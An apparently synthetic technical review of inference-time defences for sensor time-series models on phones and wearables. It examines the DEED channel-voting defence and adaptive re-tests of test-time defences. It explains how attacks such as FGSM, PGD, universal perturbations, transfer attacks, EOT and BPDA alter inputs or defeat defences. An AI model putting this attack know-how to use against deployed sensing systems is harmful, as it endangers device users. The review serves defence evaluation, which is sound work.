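# Inference-time defences for time-series models on IoT and mobile devices

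## Sensor models on devices, attacks on them, and the limits on defence

Phones, watches and networked sensors run small neural networks that turn a stream of measurements into a label, such as "walking" or "arrhythmia", or a forecast, such as the next minute's power demand. An attacker who slightly alters the measurements can often make the network give a wrong answer. The best-known defences change how engineers train the network. An inference-time defence instead protects a trained network while it is in use, without retraining it. Such defences matter mainly to device owners who cannot retrain the model and have little computing power, data or time to protect it.

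A phone can use its accelerometer to recognise its owner's activity. *New Directions in Robust Time-Series Machine Learning* (Belkhouja, 2024) uses WISDM, a dataset of readings from 36 people who carried Android phones during six activities. The accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, and the readings from each axis form a channel. The classifier takes a window of 200 consecutive readings from each channel, a table of 600 numbers, and outputs one of six activity labels. In general, a multivariate time series is a table X with n channels and T time steps, and the classifier is a function F from such tables to labels. Running F once on one window is a forward pass, the natural unit for measuring how much computation a defence needs. WISDM has three channels, while another of Belkhouja's datasets, from sensors worn all over the body, has 107.

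### How the attacks work

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly and on purpose so that the model errs. Formally it is a window X′ for which

‖X′ − X‖ₚ ≤ ε and F(X′) ≠ F(X).

The number ε is the perturbation budget, and p determines how distance is measured. With p = 2, distance means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With p = ∞, it means the largest change to any single reading.

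The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It uses the gradient of the model's loss L, the measure of error that training drives down. For each reading in the window, the gradient tells the attacker whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, write the attack for time series as

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where y is the true label. Every reading moves by exactly ε, up or down, whichever makes the loss worse. On a WISDM window that is a change of ε in the l∞ distance and of about 24.5ε in l2 (ε times the square root of 600). Tiny changes are enough because their effects add up: to a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values over all 600 readings.

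A single step is crude, since the gradient itself changes as the input moves. The iterated version takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Clip(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y))),

where Clip pulls every reading back to within ε of its original value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is this same loop, usually begun from a random point inside the budget.

On wearables, PGD's extra steps can make it much more effective than FGSM. *STAR-RL* (2026) describes attacks on a classifier for MHEALTH, an activity dataset with 23 channels from sensors on the chest, ankle and wrist. PGD made the classifier output a wrong label chosen by the attacker in 88.6% of attempts, compared with 6% for FGSM. FGSM can probably cause errors more often than that, because forcing a particular wrong label is harder than forcing any wrong label.

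Both methods are white-box attacks, because they need the model's gradients and so require access to its parameters. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. The standard workaround is to train a proxy model, the attacker's own copy of the target, on those outputs. Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, trained a "student" network on the target's predicted labels, computed attacks on the student, and then used them against the target. They found adversarial examples on all 42 datasets they tried. One of their targets was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no gradients, so hiding or lacking gradients is weak protection.

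For sensor systems, Belkhouja suggests that an attacker could gather the proxy's training data by eavesdropping, generating synthetic signals, or buying similar sensors. In his tests, attacks were less effective against the target than against the proxy. Those that fooled the proxy on 90% of windows fooled the target on 75%, and those that fooled the proxy on 70% fooled the target on 45%. *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems* reports less consistent results for wearables. Untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, mostly transferred, but targeted ones succeeded between 0% and 80% of the time, and success fell sharply as the two systems' data grew less alike.

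FGSM and PGD also need the window before they can attack it. A universal perturbation removes that need. It is one fixed pattern v, within the budget, that works on most inputs:

P(F(X + v) ≠ F(X)) ≥ 1 − η.

The attacker chooses the tolerated failure rate η, computes v in advance from a collection of examples, and adds it to whatever arrives.

### Why "small" is hard to define for a signal

The l2 and l∞ distances came into this field from work on images, where a small enough change is invisible and the picture still shows the same thing. Sensor traces can't be checked by eye in this way, because few people can look at 600 accelerometer readings and tell whether the wearer was standing or sitting.

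The distances are also a poor measure of which signals are similar. For example, the trace (0, 0, 5, 0, 0) has one spike, and (0, 0, 0, 5, 0) has the same spike one step later. The l2 distance between them is about 7.1, which is larger than the distance of 5 between the first trace and a flat trace of zeros. Dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses the time axis to find the best alignment before comparing, gives the two spiked traces a distance of zero.

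The opposite failure, where two signals can be very close and still mean different things, matters more for security. The lecture slides *Security and Robustness of Time-Series Machine Learning* list the smallest normalised l2 distance between WISDM windows for each pair of different activities. This distance is between 0.007 and 0.015 for most pairs, and 0.003 for one.

If two real windows with different labels are 0.003 apart, no defence can guarantee that both keep their labels under every change smaller than r when r is above 0.0015, because a window halfway between them would need both labels. An attack with a budget of 0.003 could turn one genuine recording into the other, and the model would then be right to change its answer. These distances are minima over all pairs, so the smallest could come from a single window that is mislabelled or straddles a change of activity. Even so, a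 robustness figure at a given ε is hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the classes are.

For this reason, some work on sensors defines the attack budget as the number of channels an attacker may alter, and some requires the altered signal to remain physically plausible. Plausibility depends on the task. Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, point out that a vibration signal for fault diagnosis has to stay within the sensor's possible range, whereas an attack on a controller is meaningful only within the feedback loop, where each altered reading changes what the machine does next.

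### What the device allows a defender

Five limits shape the choice of defence on a device.

- Processing power and memory are small. Manufacturers typically train a model on a large server and compress it before installing it, and a defence that adds a second big network may simply not fit.
- Energy comes from a battery, and every additional forward pass uses some of it.
- The answer has to arrive while it is still useful, which for a fall alarm means soon.
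- Data are scarce. Belkhouja describes real-world time-series datasets as typically small and heavily unbalanced between classes, and the device's owner may hold fewer labelled windows still.
- Retraining may be out of the question, either because privacy concerns put the patients' data off limits or because the model came from a third party.

On their own, the first three limits are reasons not to use inference-time defences. Adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples into the training data, adds no computation to a forward pass. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis et al., 2026) summarises an earlier survey of models on microcontrollers, which lists adversarial training among the few feasible protections and rules out many standard security mechanisms as too heavy. A manufacturer that has the data and the model may therefore do better to train for robustness,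 if it can accept some loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. The last two limits favour inference-time defences, because an owner who cannot retrain the model can defend it only while it is in use.

Published work has neglected that owner. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 works from 2019 to 2025. Roughly a third of the attack papers concerned adversarial attacks, but none of the defence papers did. The imbalance is striking, even though their search must have missed some defences, since Belkhouja's thesis contains one for mobile applications.

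Latency limits how many forward passes a defence can run per decision. As a rough estimate, if a watch must produce one label per second and a forward pass takes 10 ms, a defence can use at most 1,000 / 10 = 100 passes, which would leave no time for reading the sensors or running the radio. If the watch must produce a label every 200 ms, the limit drops to 20.

Energy will usually become the limit sooner. At one label per second, the undefended watch computes for 14.4 minutes a day. A defence that needs 20 passes per decision raises this to 4.8 hours, and one that needs 100 keeps the processor running continuously.

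Measured running times cover this whole range. *TimeGuard* (2026) timed three existing inference-time defences on forecasting models for road-traffic data. Two hundred forecasts took 2.5 seconds without a defence and 9.9, 38.4 and 278.3 seconds with the three defences, or about 4, 15 and 111 times as long. The slowest would exceed the watch's budget, and it was barely better than guessing at telling attacked inputs from clean ones. The defences were tested against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training, so their detection scores are weak evidence of how well they would detect adversarial examples. Their running times still show how slow an inference-time defence can be.

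### The same hardware constrains attackers

A body-worn system consists of separate devices, and an attacker has to break into each one. Belkhouja describes several ways to do this, including injecting faults into a sensor, or jamming its radio link and transmitting in its place. Doing this to every sensor at once is close to impossible, so he assumes an attacker who controls only some channels. An attacker with fewer channels has to make a larger change to each. This weakens attacks but does not stop them. On one smart-home dataset, PGD with access to under 40% of the channels caused an 80% drop in accuracy.

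Attackers are also constrained by time, because readings arrive as a stream and an attacker who waits for the complete window can no longer alter its beginning. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on household power forecasts that works within this limit by using a short rolling buffer. It alters fewer than 10% of time steps, yet it raised the forecast error on those steps by a factor of up to 2.42. It attacks when the model's prediction interval is unusually wide, which the paper treats as high confidence, though a wide interval ordinarily indicates uncertainty.

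A universal perturbation is a single pattern computed in advance to work across many inputs, so the attacker doesn't have to wait to see the signal. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) tested such perturbations on models that recognise activities from how a moving body disturbs Wi-Fi signals. A pattern with a tenth of the signal's power fooled the models 59.1% of the time on one benchmark and 72.3% on another. Constraining the pattern to be realistic cut those rates to 30.3% and 20.5%, with wide variation between models.

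Attackers are becoming able to compute perturbations faster, which helps them meet the time limit. Baronov and colleagues trained a generator network that produces a perturbation in one forward pass and needs no gradients from the target at the moment of attack. They report results close to those of iterated methods on three single-channel datasets. The generator still takes the whole window as input, so the attacker must wait for the full window before computing the perturbation.

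It is unknown how well these attacks would work on a real wrist-worn device. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026), a survey of 127 papers, found hardware tests of attacks on Wi-Fi and radar sensing, with 70–97% success, but no hardware tests on wearable motion sensors. Claims of stealth also need scrutiny. *STAR-RL* is designed to steer its changes towards noisy sensors, where a monitor should be less likely to notice them. As evidence, it reports that 51.35% of the perturbation's energy went into gyroscopes and magnetometers. However, those sensors supply 12 of the dataset's 23 channels, or 52%, so an even spread would have given about the same figure.

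### Kinds of defence and kinds of attacker

Training-time defences act before, during or after training to produce a more robust model. Inference-time defences act on the model's inputs, its outputs or the choice of model, without changing the model itself. They fall into six main kinds.

Voting runs the model on several altered copies of a window, or runs several models, and takes the majority label. Smoothing also averages over many randomly altered copies, but it controls the randomness to give a certified radius, the distance from the input within which the label provably cannot change. Detection scores each window and rejects suspicious ones. Its errors are measured by the false rejection rate (clean windows rejected) and the false acceptance rate (attacked windows let through). Purification rebuilds a clean version of the window before classification, usually with a second neural network.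 Model replacement changes the model that classifies the window, so that an attack prepared against one model is used on a different one. Input filtering applies fixed signal processing that takes little compute, such as a low-pass filter or coarser rounding.

Real systems combine these defences, and some work partly at training time and partly in use. *WearGuard* (2025), a defence for wearable motion sensors that recovers over 85% of clean accuracy under four attacks, combines a light network that reconstructs the signal with a module that works on the classifier's learned representations. An owner who cannot modify the classifier could use only the reconstruction network. Detection is also harder on cheap hardware. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) notes that wireless links, temperature swings and ageing components already make ordinary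 inputs noisy, so a detector has to tell that noise from an attack.

How effective these defences appear depends on what the attacker knows about them. When a defence D alters the input, an oblivious attacker ignores it and searches for a change δ that raises L(F(X + δ), y), the loss of the undefended model. An adaptive attacker knows how D works and searches for a δ that raises L(F(D(X + δ)), y), the loss of the defended model.

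Suppose the defence D is a low-pass filter. FGSM tends to produce a jagged perturbation, which the filter smooths out, and accuracy recovers. An adaptive attacker would look for a slow drift that passes through the filter. Whether an attacker adapts to the defence is separate from whether they have white-box or black-box access to the model. An attacker who has every parameter of the model may still not know about the filter, and one who can only send queries may adapt to it by training a proxy on the filtered system's answers.

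Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the system still classifies correctly under a stated attack, has the same dependence. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), a study of a deployed sensor classifier at a particle accelerator, treats every such figure as an optimistic upper bound, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. The figure can be far above the true robust accuracy if the test uses an oblivious attacker, one who doesn't know about the defence. *Temporal Adversarial Attacks on Time Series and Reinforcement Learning Systems* reports a 6–23% drop in performance for current defences under adaptive attack, though only 15 of the 127 papers it covers are about defence. In industrial systems, Alsaidlani and colleagues found that researchers mostly test defences under simplified assumptions about the attacker,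 so the size of the drop there is largely unmeasured.

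## DEED: voting over random subsets of sensor channels

An attacker who has broken into one or two sensors controls only some of a model's channels. A defender can exploit this by running the model several times on the same window, hiding different channels each time, and checking whether the labels agree. *Analyzing Deep Learning for Time-Series Data Through Adversarial Lens* (2020) uses this idea in Dynamic Ensembles for Error Detection (DEED), an early inference-time defence for multichannel sensor data. Belkhouja and Doppa designed it for phones and networked sensors, particularly for health monitoring, where privacy concerns can prevent retraining.

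DEED is the defence in the MTS-AdLens (Multivariate Time-Series Adversarial Lens) framework. The framework also includes an attack that alters a limited number of channels. Both the defence and the attack start from a ranking of the channels by how much the model depends on each.

### Ranking the channels

Critical-channel analysis measures how much accuracy the model loses when a channel goes silent. It needs the trained model and a set of labelled windows, on which the model has accuracy A. For each channel i, the analyst sets that channel to zero in every window, runs the model again and computes the score

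sᵢ = A − A(channel i set to zero).

The channel with the highest score is the most critical. The analyst ranks it first, keeps it at zero, and repeats the test on the remaining channels until every channel has a rank.

Keeping removed channels at zero only partly accounts for overlap between sensors. Suppose two accelerometers on the same wrist record nearly the same motion. Zeroing either one has little effect while the other still works, so both score low, even if the model would fail with both removed. The other accelerometer rises sharply in the ranking only after the procedure removes one of them.

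The procedure measures accuracy n(n + 1)/2 times for n channels, which is 666 times for 36 channels and 5,778 for 107. With 500 labelled windows and 10 ms per forward pass, the ranking would take about 55 minutes for the smaller system and 8 hours for the larger one. The owner only has to run it once, so a phone could do it overnight while charging, though finding 500 labelled windows may be harder.

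An attacker runs the same analysis on a proxy model and alters only the top-ranked channels. In Belkhouja's tests with universal perturbations, attacking top-ranked channels did more damage than attacking randomly chosen ones, and attacking a few critical channels could do more damage than attacking a larger random selection. He also found that two networks with different architectures can rank the same channels differently. The attacker's ranking is therefore only a rough guide to the target model's, and DEED depends partly on this difference.

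### From a ranking to a vote

For each window, DEED works as follows.

1. Run the model on the complete window and record its label, ŷ.
2. Draw K channels to keep, giving critical channels a better chance of staying.
3. Set all the other channels to zero and run the model on the result.
4. Repeat the draw and the run until there are MAX labels.
5. Take the most common of these labels, ŷ_vote.
6. If ŷ_vote differs from ŷ, report an error.

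The device can then reject the window or use ŷ_vote in place of ŷ. DEED needs no second network, so it uses almost no additional memory, but it requires MAX + 1 forward passes per decision.

DEED favours critical channels because they are often enough to identify the activity, whereas a purely random handful may carry very little information about it. But the attacker also targets critical channels. In the extreme case, where DEED always keeps the eight most critical channels and the attacker has altered the top seven, every vote uses all seven altered channels.

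It is unclear how strongly DEED favours the more critical channels, because the formula in the thesis does not match its example. Belkhouja bases the chance of dropping a channel on the exponential density (1/n)e^(−x/n). For five channels, evaluating this at x = 1 to 5 and rescaling the values to sum to one gives 0.29, 0.23, 0.19, 0.16 and 0.13, from the least critical channel to the most critical. The example in the thesis has 0.797, 0.155, 0.035, 0.006 and 0.007. These mostly fall by a factor of four to six per step, compared with 1.2 for the formula. The last value is also higher than the one before it, which suggests that the example's values are frequencies from a random sample.

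The difference affects how much the votes can vary. If DEED drops one channel out of five, about 24 of 30 draws would drop the same channel under the printed probabilities, and those 24 runs would be identical. Under the formula, no channel would be dropped in more than about nine of the 30. The pseudocode is also ambiguous because it draws the channels to keep from what the text describes as the dropout distribution. Taken literally, that would keep the least critical channels. The text makes the intention clear, but anyone who rebuilds DEED has to choose the probabilities.

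### What the vote has to rely on

PAMAP2, one of the datasets in the study, has 36 channels. Suppose an attacker alters 7 of them, about 20%, and DEED keeps 8, drawn uniformly at random. The chance that a draw contains no attacked channel is

C(29, 8) / C(36, 8) = 4,292,145 / 30,260,340 ≈ 0.14,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. So about four draws in 30 would be clean. Another 36% of draws would contain one attacked channel, and the remaining half would contain two or more.

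Favouring critical channels is unlikely to improve these odds. If the attacker's choice of channels were unrelated to the defender's ranking, the average chance of a clean draw would still be 14%. An attacker who also prefers critical channels will hit the kept ones more often, which lowers that chance.

Clean draws therefore fall far short of a majority. They could still win because PAMAP2 has 18 activities, and four correct votes might be enough if the other 26 were spread thinly over the remaining labels. It would be unwise to count on this, because a targeted attack concentrates the wrong votes on one label. The zeros may do the same, for instance if the model tends to classify a mostly zero window as "standing".

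Otherwise, the model has to give the right label even when some of the kept channels are attacked. This is difficult for a model that simply adds up its channels, because hiding channels removes, on average, the same proportion of the genuine evidence as of the attack. In a toy example, each genuine channel adds 1 to the evidence for the right label and each attacked channel subtracts 5. The complete window totals 29 − 35 = −6, so the model errs. A draw with one attacked channel totals 7 − 5 = 2 and is labelled correctly, but a draw with two totals 6 − 10 = −4 and is not. The right label then gets 50.3% of the votes on average. If each attacked channel subtracts 8 instead, only the 14% of draws with no attacked channel are labelled correctly.

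Real networks are more complicated than a sum, which probably helps DEED. FGSM and PGD compute their changes from the gradient at the complete window. Setting 28 channels to zero alters the gradient, so a change that pushed the model strongly towards an error may now have little effect. This helps against an oblivious attacker, but an adaptive one could look for a change that works across many random subsets.

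Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, derived a provable guarantee from the same count of clean draws. Their guarantee requires more than half of the draws to be clean, so it does not cover this example.

The vote also needs a model that works with most of its input missing. Levine and Feizi trained their image classifier on inputs with most pixels removed and encoded a missing pixel differently from every real colour. DEED uses an ordinary model and fills the missing channels with zeros, which are also valid sensor readings.

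Later experiments by Belkhouja and his colleagues suggest that setting channels to zero can greatly reduce accuracy. They studied wearable devices that fill a failed sensor's channels with zeros. On two activity datasets, one a version of PAMAP2 with three accelerometers and five activities, losing a single sensor cut average accuracy by more than 20%. In the worked example, DEED hides a much larger share of the channels, 28 of 36. The two experiments used different networks and versions of the data, and a vote can be more accurate than its individual members, but it is still surprising that DEED's accuracy holds up as well as Belkhouja reports.

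Training can make a model more tolerant of missing sensors. *HeteroWear* (2026) measures how much of its performance an activity classifier keeps when sensors disappear during use. A model trained from scratch kept 76.0%, and one first trained to reconstruct hidden readings kept 73.9%. Dropping sensors during training raised the figure to 81.1%. A manufacturer could prepare a model for DEED this way, but an owner who cannot retrain the model is limited to the tolerance it already has.

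Better filling might help that owner. Belkhouja and his colleagues developed a method for the failed-sensor problem. For each combination of missing sensors, it searches in advance for a fixed replacement pattern that changes the classifier's output as little as possible. With one missing sensor, accuracy stayed within about 5% of the original on all four datasets tested. DEED could not store a pattern for each of the 30 million ways to keep 8 channels out of 36, but it could use 30 subsets fixed in advance and store their patterns in roughly 100 kB for windows of 30 readings. However, fixed subsets would be easier for an adaptive attacker to target.

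### Results on four datasets

The tests used four datasets. PAMAP2 comes from nine people doing 18 physical activities. Opportunity Activity Recognition (OAR) also has 18 activity classes, recorded through 107 channels of body-worn sensors. DLA contains readings from 24 ultrasound sensors that track a robot in a room, and SH comes from environmental sensors in a home. The classifier was a small network with three convolutional layers, and each input window held 30 readings per channel.

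Belkhouja set MAX to 30 because accuracy stopped improving there. More votes reduce random variation in the result, but they can't help if the wrong label is the most likely outcome for a random subset. The table gives his results in per cent, with the accuracy of the vote before the slash and the detection accuracy after it. He defines detection accuracy as the share of reported errors that were real errors.

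| Channels attacked | PAMAP2 | OAR | SH | DLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| 10% | 100 / 96.8 | 100 / 94 | 100 / 95 | 100 / 97.2 |
| 20% | 97.0 / 82 | 98.0 / 88 | 100 / 85 | 100 / 90 |
| 30% | 92.3 / 78.6 | 92.5 / 82.5 | 97.2 / 85 | 97.5 / 89 |
| 35% | 87.4 / 61 | 87.8 / 62.5 | 91.1 / 84 | 90.8 / 80 |

The vote remains accurate even when almost every draw includes an attacked channel. At 30% on PAMAP2, the attacker alters 11 channels. If DEED keeps 12 at random, only 0.4% of draws avoid all the attacked channels, and nearly nine windows in ten would have no such draw among their 30. Yet the vote was right 92.3% of the time. Most of those correct votes must have come from inputs that still contained part of the attack, so the result is better evidence that these particular attacks were fragile than that DEED can avoid them.

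The voting and detection figures are also hard to reconcile. DEED reports an error exactly when the vote differs from the first prediction. If the vote is always right, DEED reports every error and raises no false alarms, so detection should be perfect too. But on SH with 20% of channels attacked, the vote scored 100% and detection scored 85%. The figures may come from different runs. Alternatively, the attacks may have caused very few errors, leaving DEED little to defend against. A handful of false alarms, too rare to show in the rounded voting accuracy, could then have made up 15% of the reports.

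The DEED results don't include the undefended accuracy under the same attacks, which would help to settle this. Elsewhere in the chapter, Belkhouja reports that FGSM limited to 30% of channels raised the error rate to as much as 20%, and that attacking 20% of channels cut accuracy on OAR by around half. DEED's 98% on OAR would be a modest gain over the FGSM result and a large one over the OAR result.

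### The comparison with adversarial training

One argument for DEED is that adversarial training works badly on time series. Belkhouja retrained the WISDM phone-accelerometer classifier on FGSM and PGD examples, and its accuracy fell from 93% to 78%. He attributes the drop to the closeness of windows from different activities, which meant that the model was trained on some adversarial examples with the wrong label.

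On the four datasets used for DEED, the adversarially trained models had accuracies between 60% and 81%, well below DEED in every row. Their accuracy barely changed under attack. On PAMAP2 it was 70% with no channels attacked and 72% with 35% attacked. Nearly all of the shortfall was therefore present even without an attack.

The comparison probably overstates DEED's advantage. The evaluation counted only windows that the original model had classified correctly, excluding its ordinary mistakes. If that model is right on 90% of clean windows, DEED's 87.4% on PAMAP2 with 35% of channels attacked would correspond to about 79% of all windows, unless the vote also corrected some of those mistakes. If the 72% for adversarial training refers to all windows, DEED's lead would then shrink from 15 points to 7. The adversarially trained model was also not trained on the attacks in this test. Belkhouja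 attributes its instability partly to training that did not prepare it for attacks on a limited number of channels.

More recent results suggest that the loss on WISDM is far from typical. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) applied PGD-based adversarial training to InceptionTime, a standard convolutional network for time series, on the UCR archive of 128 datasets. Clean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 80.7%, while accuracy under PGD rose from 43.7% to 53.8%. These series have a single channel, and the attacker could change any reading by up to 0.1, so the robustness figures don't apply to attacks on a few channels. But the small loss of clean accuracy weakens the argument that adversarial training is unsuitable for time series.

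Han also tested a method similar to DEED's vote that requires training. It averages the outputs of six copies of the network, five trained with different random or smoothing changes to the input and one trained without any. One copy had half of all its input readings set to zero and still reached 77.9% accuracy on clean data. The average of all six reached 83.9%, slightly more than the original model, and 55.9% under PGD. It beat adversarial training against five of six white-box attacks and took less than a third of the training time. When a single network instead used one of the changes at random for each run, clean accuracy fell to 62.1%. Input changes seem to work much better when each network has trained with its own change. The ensemble needs six networks in memory, and Han ran it on a desktop graphics card.

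### Running time on a phone

Belkhouja timed DEED on a Samsung Galaxy S10, a 2019 phone with a Snapdragon 855 processor, and found that it took 15 to 17 times as long as ordinary inference. This is useful evidence because few defences in this field have been timed on a real mobile device. However, the timing used 20 votes, while the accuracy results used 30. If the time grows in proportion to the number of forward passes, which rises from 21 to 31, DEED with 30 votes would take 22 to 25 times as long as ordinary inference.

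On the example watch from the previous section, each decision would take about a quarter of a second, which is fast enough for most activity tracking. Battery drain is the bigger problem, because the watch would spend five to six hours a day computing.

Belkhouja suggests reducing the computation by skipping operations on the zeroed channels, which would save most in networks that keep channels separate through many layers. A device could also stop voting once the result is certain. With 30 votes, a label wins once it has 16, so a window whose votes all agree would need about half the usual passes.

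Another option is to run DEED only when the first prediction would trigger something important, such as a fall alarm. This catches attackers who cause false alarms but not those who suppress real ones, because the first prediction then looks harmless and the vote never takes place.

### How demanding the test was

The most important setting is K, the number of channels to keep. Belkhouja chose it with knowledge of the attack, setting it slightly above the number of attacked channels after trying the full range of attack sizes on each dataset. This is probably because any subset larger than the number of attacked channels must include at least one unattacked channel. A real defender doesn't know how many channels the attacker controls and has to choose one value of K in advance.

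The results don't show the trade-off in choosing K. A small K makes clean draws more common but gives the model little information, while a large K lets more of the attack through. If DEED keeps 8 of 36 channels because its owner expects 7 to be attacked, but the attacker controls 13, the share of clean draws falls from 14% to under 2%. There are no figures for how accuracy would change in such a mismatch.

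This also leaves the false rejection rate unknown. With no attack, DEED raised no false alarms because the vote agreed with the model on every window. But if K followed the size of the attack in this row as well, that result doesn't apply to a device that hides 28 channels all day in case of an attack. Even a low rate would be a nuisance, since a device that produces one label per second would raise 864 false alarms a day if it rejected 1% of clean windows.

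The attackers were black-box and oblivious, so they trained a proxy, ranked its channels and computed their changes without accounting for DEED. Belkhouja acknowledges relying on this, writing that the proxy's critical channels can differ from the target's. A white-box attacker could compute the target's exact ranking, and a black-box attacker could estimate it better by training several proxies with different architectures and choosing the channels on which they agree.

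DEED sensibly relies on the difficulty of breaking into every sensor at once, but that difficulty more directly limits the number of devices an attacker controls than the number of channels. If 36 channels come from three devices with 12 channels each, an attacker who takes over one device controls a third of the channels, which is at the upper end of what Belkhouja tested.

### Later work

No one, including its designers, seems to have published a re-test of DEED. *Security and Robustness of Time-Series Machine Learning*, the 2025 slides on this line of research, omits it. The slides cover several methods for training more robust models and the pattern-filling method for failed sensors, and describe adversarial training as the most successful empirical defence.

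The group probably changed direction because it found better ways to train. Its later methods replace the l2 and l∞ distances with measures suited to signals, such as statistical features of the window or alignment in time. Belkhouja concludes that training for robustness reduces accuracy on time series unless it uses such measures. On this view, the drop from 93% to 78% on WISDM came from a poor choice of distance. That removes one of the two original arguments for DEED, but the other still holds because better training methods don't help an owner who cannot retrain the model.

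Work on sensor failure suggests splitting the input by sensor instead. *Sensor-Specific Transformer (PatchTST) Ensembles with Test-Matched Augmentation* (2025) trains a separate model for each wearable sensor and combines the models' output probabilities. Losing any one device lowered the macro-F1 score, an average of per-class accuracy scores, by less than 0.9 percentage points. The paper tested only missing sensors, though, and an attacked sensor is worse because it can contribute a confident wrong answer.

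DEED could adopt the same split by keeping or hiding whole devices. In the example with three devices, one of them compromised, a draw that keeps a single device is clean two times out of three, compared with about once in 900 when drawing 13 individual channels at random. Only three draws are possible, so the vote would need 4 forward passes instead of the 31 DEED used.

However, the model must be able to recognise the activity from one device alone. If it labels 90% of windows correctly from each device, and its mistakes on different devices are independent, it is right on both clean devices about 81% of the time. When it is wrong on one of them, the vote can end in a three-way tie or go to the attacker.

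## What happened when test-time defences met adaptive attacks

Nobody seems to have re-tested DEED, but researchers have attacked many inference-time defences for image classifiers, and most lost much of their reported robustness. Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine defences that run an optimisation on every input in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). All nine scored below their published figures, and none improved a model that was already robust.

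These tests used small photographs and ran on graphics cards, so the numbers don't carry over to time-series models on a watch. The attack methods still apply, because they depend on how a defence computes its answer rather than on the kind of data.

### Obfuscated gradients

A defence that makes the gradient of the loss useless will stop PGD even if adversarial examples are as common as before. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and found it in seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

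For example, suppose a device rounds every reading to the nearest 0.1 before classifying the window. A reading of 0.537 becomes 0.5, and so does any reading close to it. The gradient through the rounding step is therefore zero, so FGSM adds ε times zero and leaves the window unchanged. The defence would appear to resist FGSM perfectly, even though changing the reading from 0.537 to 0.551 would change the model's input from 0.5 to 0.6.

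Randomness can have a similar effect, because a gradient computed for one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. Long chains of computation can also have this effect, because the gradient shrinks to almost zero or becomes extremely large.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack has failed for one of these reasons:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterated one.
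- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the attack's success.

### How attackers recover a usable gradient

Against a random defence, attackers use expectation over transformation (EOT). At every step of the attack, they compute the gradient for n random draws r₁, …, rₙ and follow the average:

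∇ₓE[L(F(x; r), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓL(F(x; rᵢ), y).

The average points towards changes that work on most draws. The attacker has to take it at every step, because averaging the finished perturbations from n separate attacks mostly combines n perturbations that fail.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with steps that block the gradient. Suppose the defence applies a function g to the window and then runs the model, giving F(g(x)). The attacker runs the real g on the way forward, but on the way back pretends that it was a smooth function with similar output. If g changes its input only slightly, the simplest choice is to pretend that it did nothing:

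∇ₓF(g(x)) ≈ ∇F(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

In the rounding example, the attacker computes the gradient at the rounded value, 0.5, and applies the step to the original reading, 0.537. After a few steps in the same direction, the reading passes 0.55 and the rounded value jumps to 0.6. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

Two other methods avoid using the defence's gradient. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on the undefended model and sends the perturbed input through the defence. In a query attack, the attacker sends the defended model many slightly different inputs and learns from its outputs. Some query attacks need the model's probabilities, while others need only its predicted label.

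### Nine defences that optimise on every input

Croce and colleagues tested nine defences. Seven purify the input, and two adapt the model's internal values to each input. All nine are iterative, and seven need a second network. Three involve randomness, and one draws on a collection of other images.

The tests used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. In most of them, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attackers knew the defence and all its parameters, but not its random draws. In the table, "model alone" is the robust accuracy of the same model without the defence. Accuracies are percentages, and the last column gives running time as a multiple of ordinary inference.

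| Defence | Claimed | Re-tested | Model alone | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF: adds a layer that settles towards stable points | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| HD: raises the loss for all labels at once | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Anti-adversary: raises confidence in the first prediction | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| AID-purifier: lowers the score of an attack detector | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
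| Contrastive purification: restores agreement between altered copies | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| ATLD+: moves the input towards what a second network scores as clean | 65.1 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
| Closed-loop control: corrects the model's internal values (budget of 2) | 50 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Self-supervised purification: makes predictions on altered copies agree | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Score-based purification: adds noise, then removes it with a second network | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

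In the first five rows, the underlying model was already robust because of its training. Four of the defences made it slightly worse, and the anti-adversary made no difference. Some of these gaps are only one or two points on 1,000 images, so the evidence that the defences didn't help is stronger than the evidence that they did harm.

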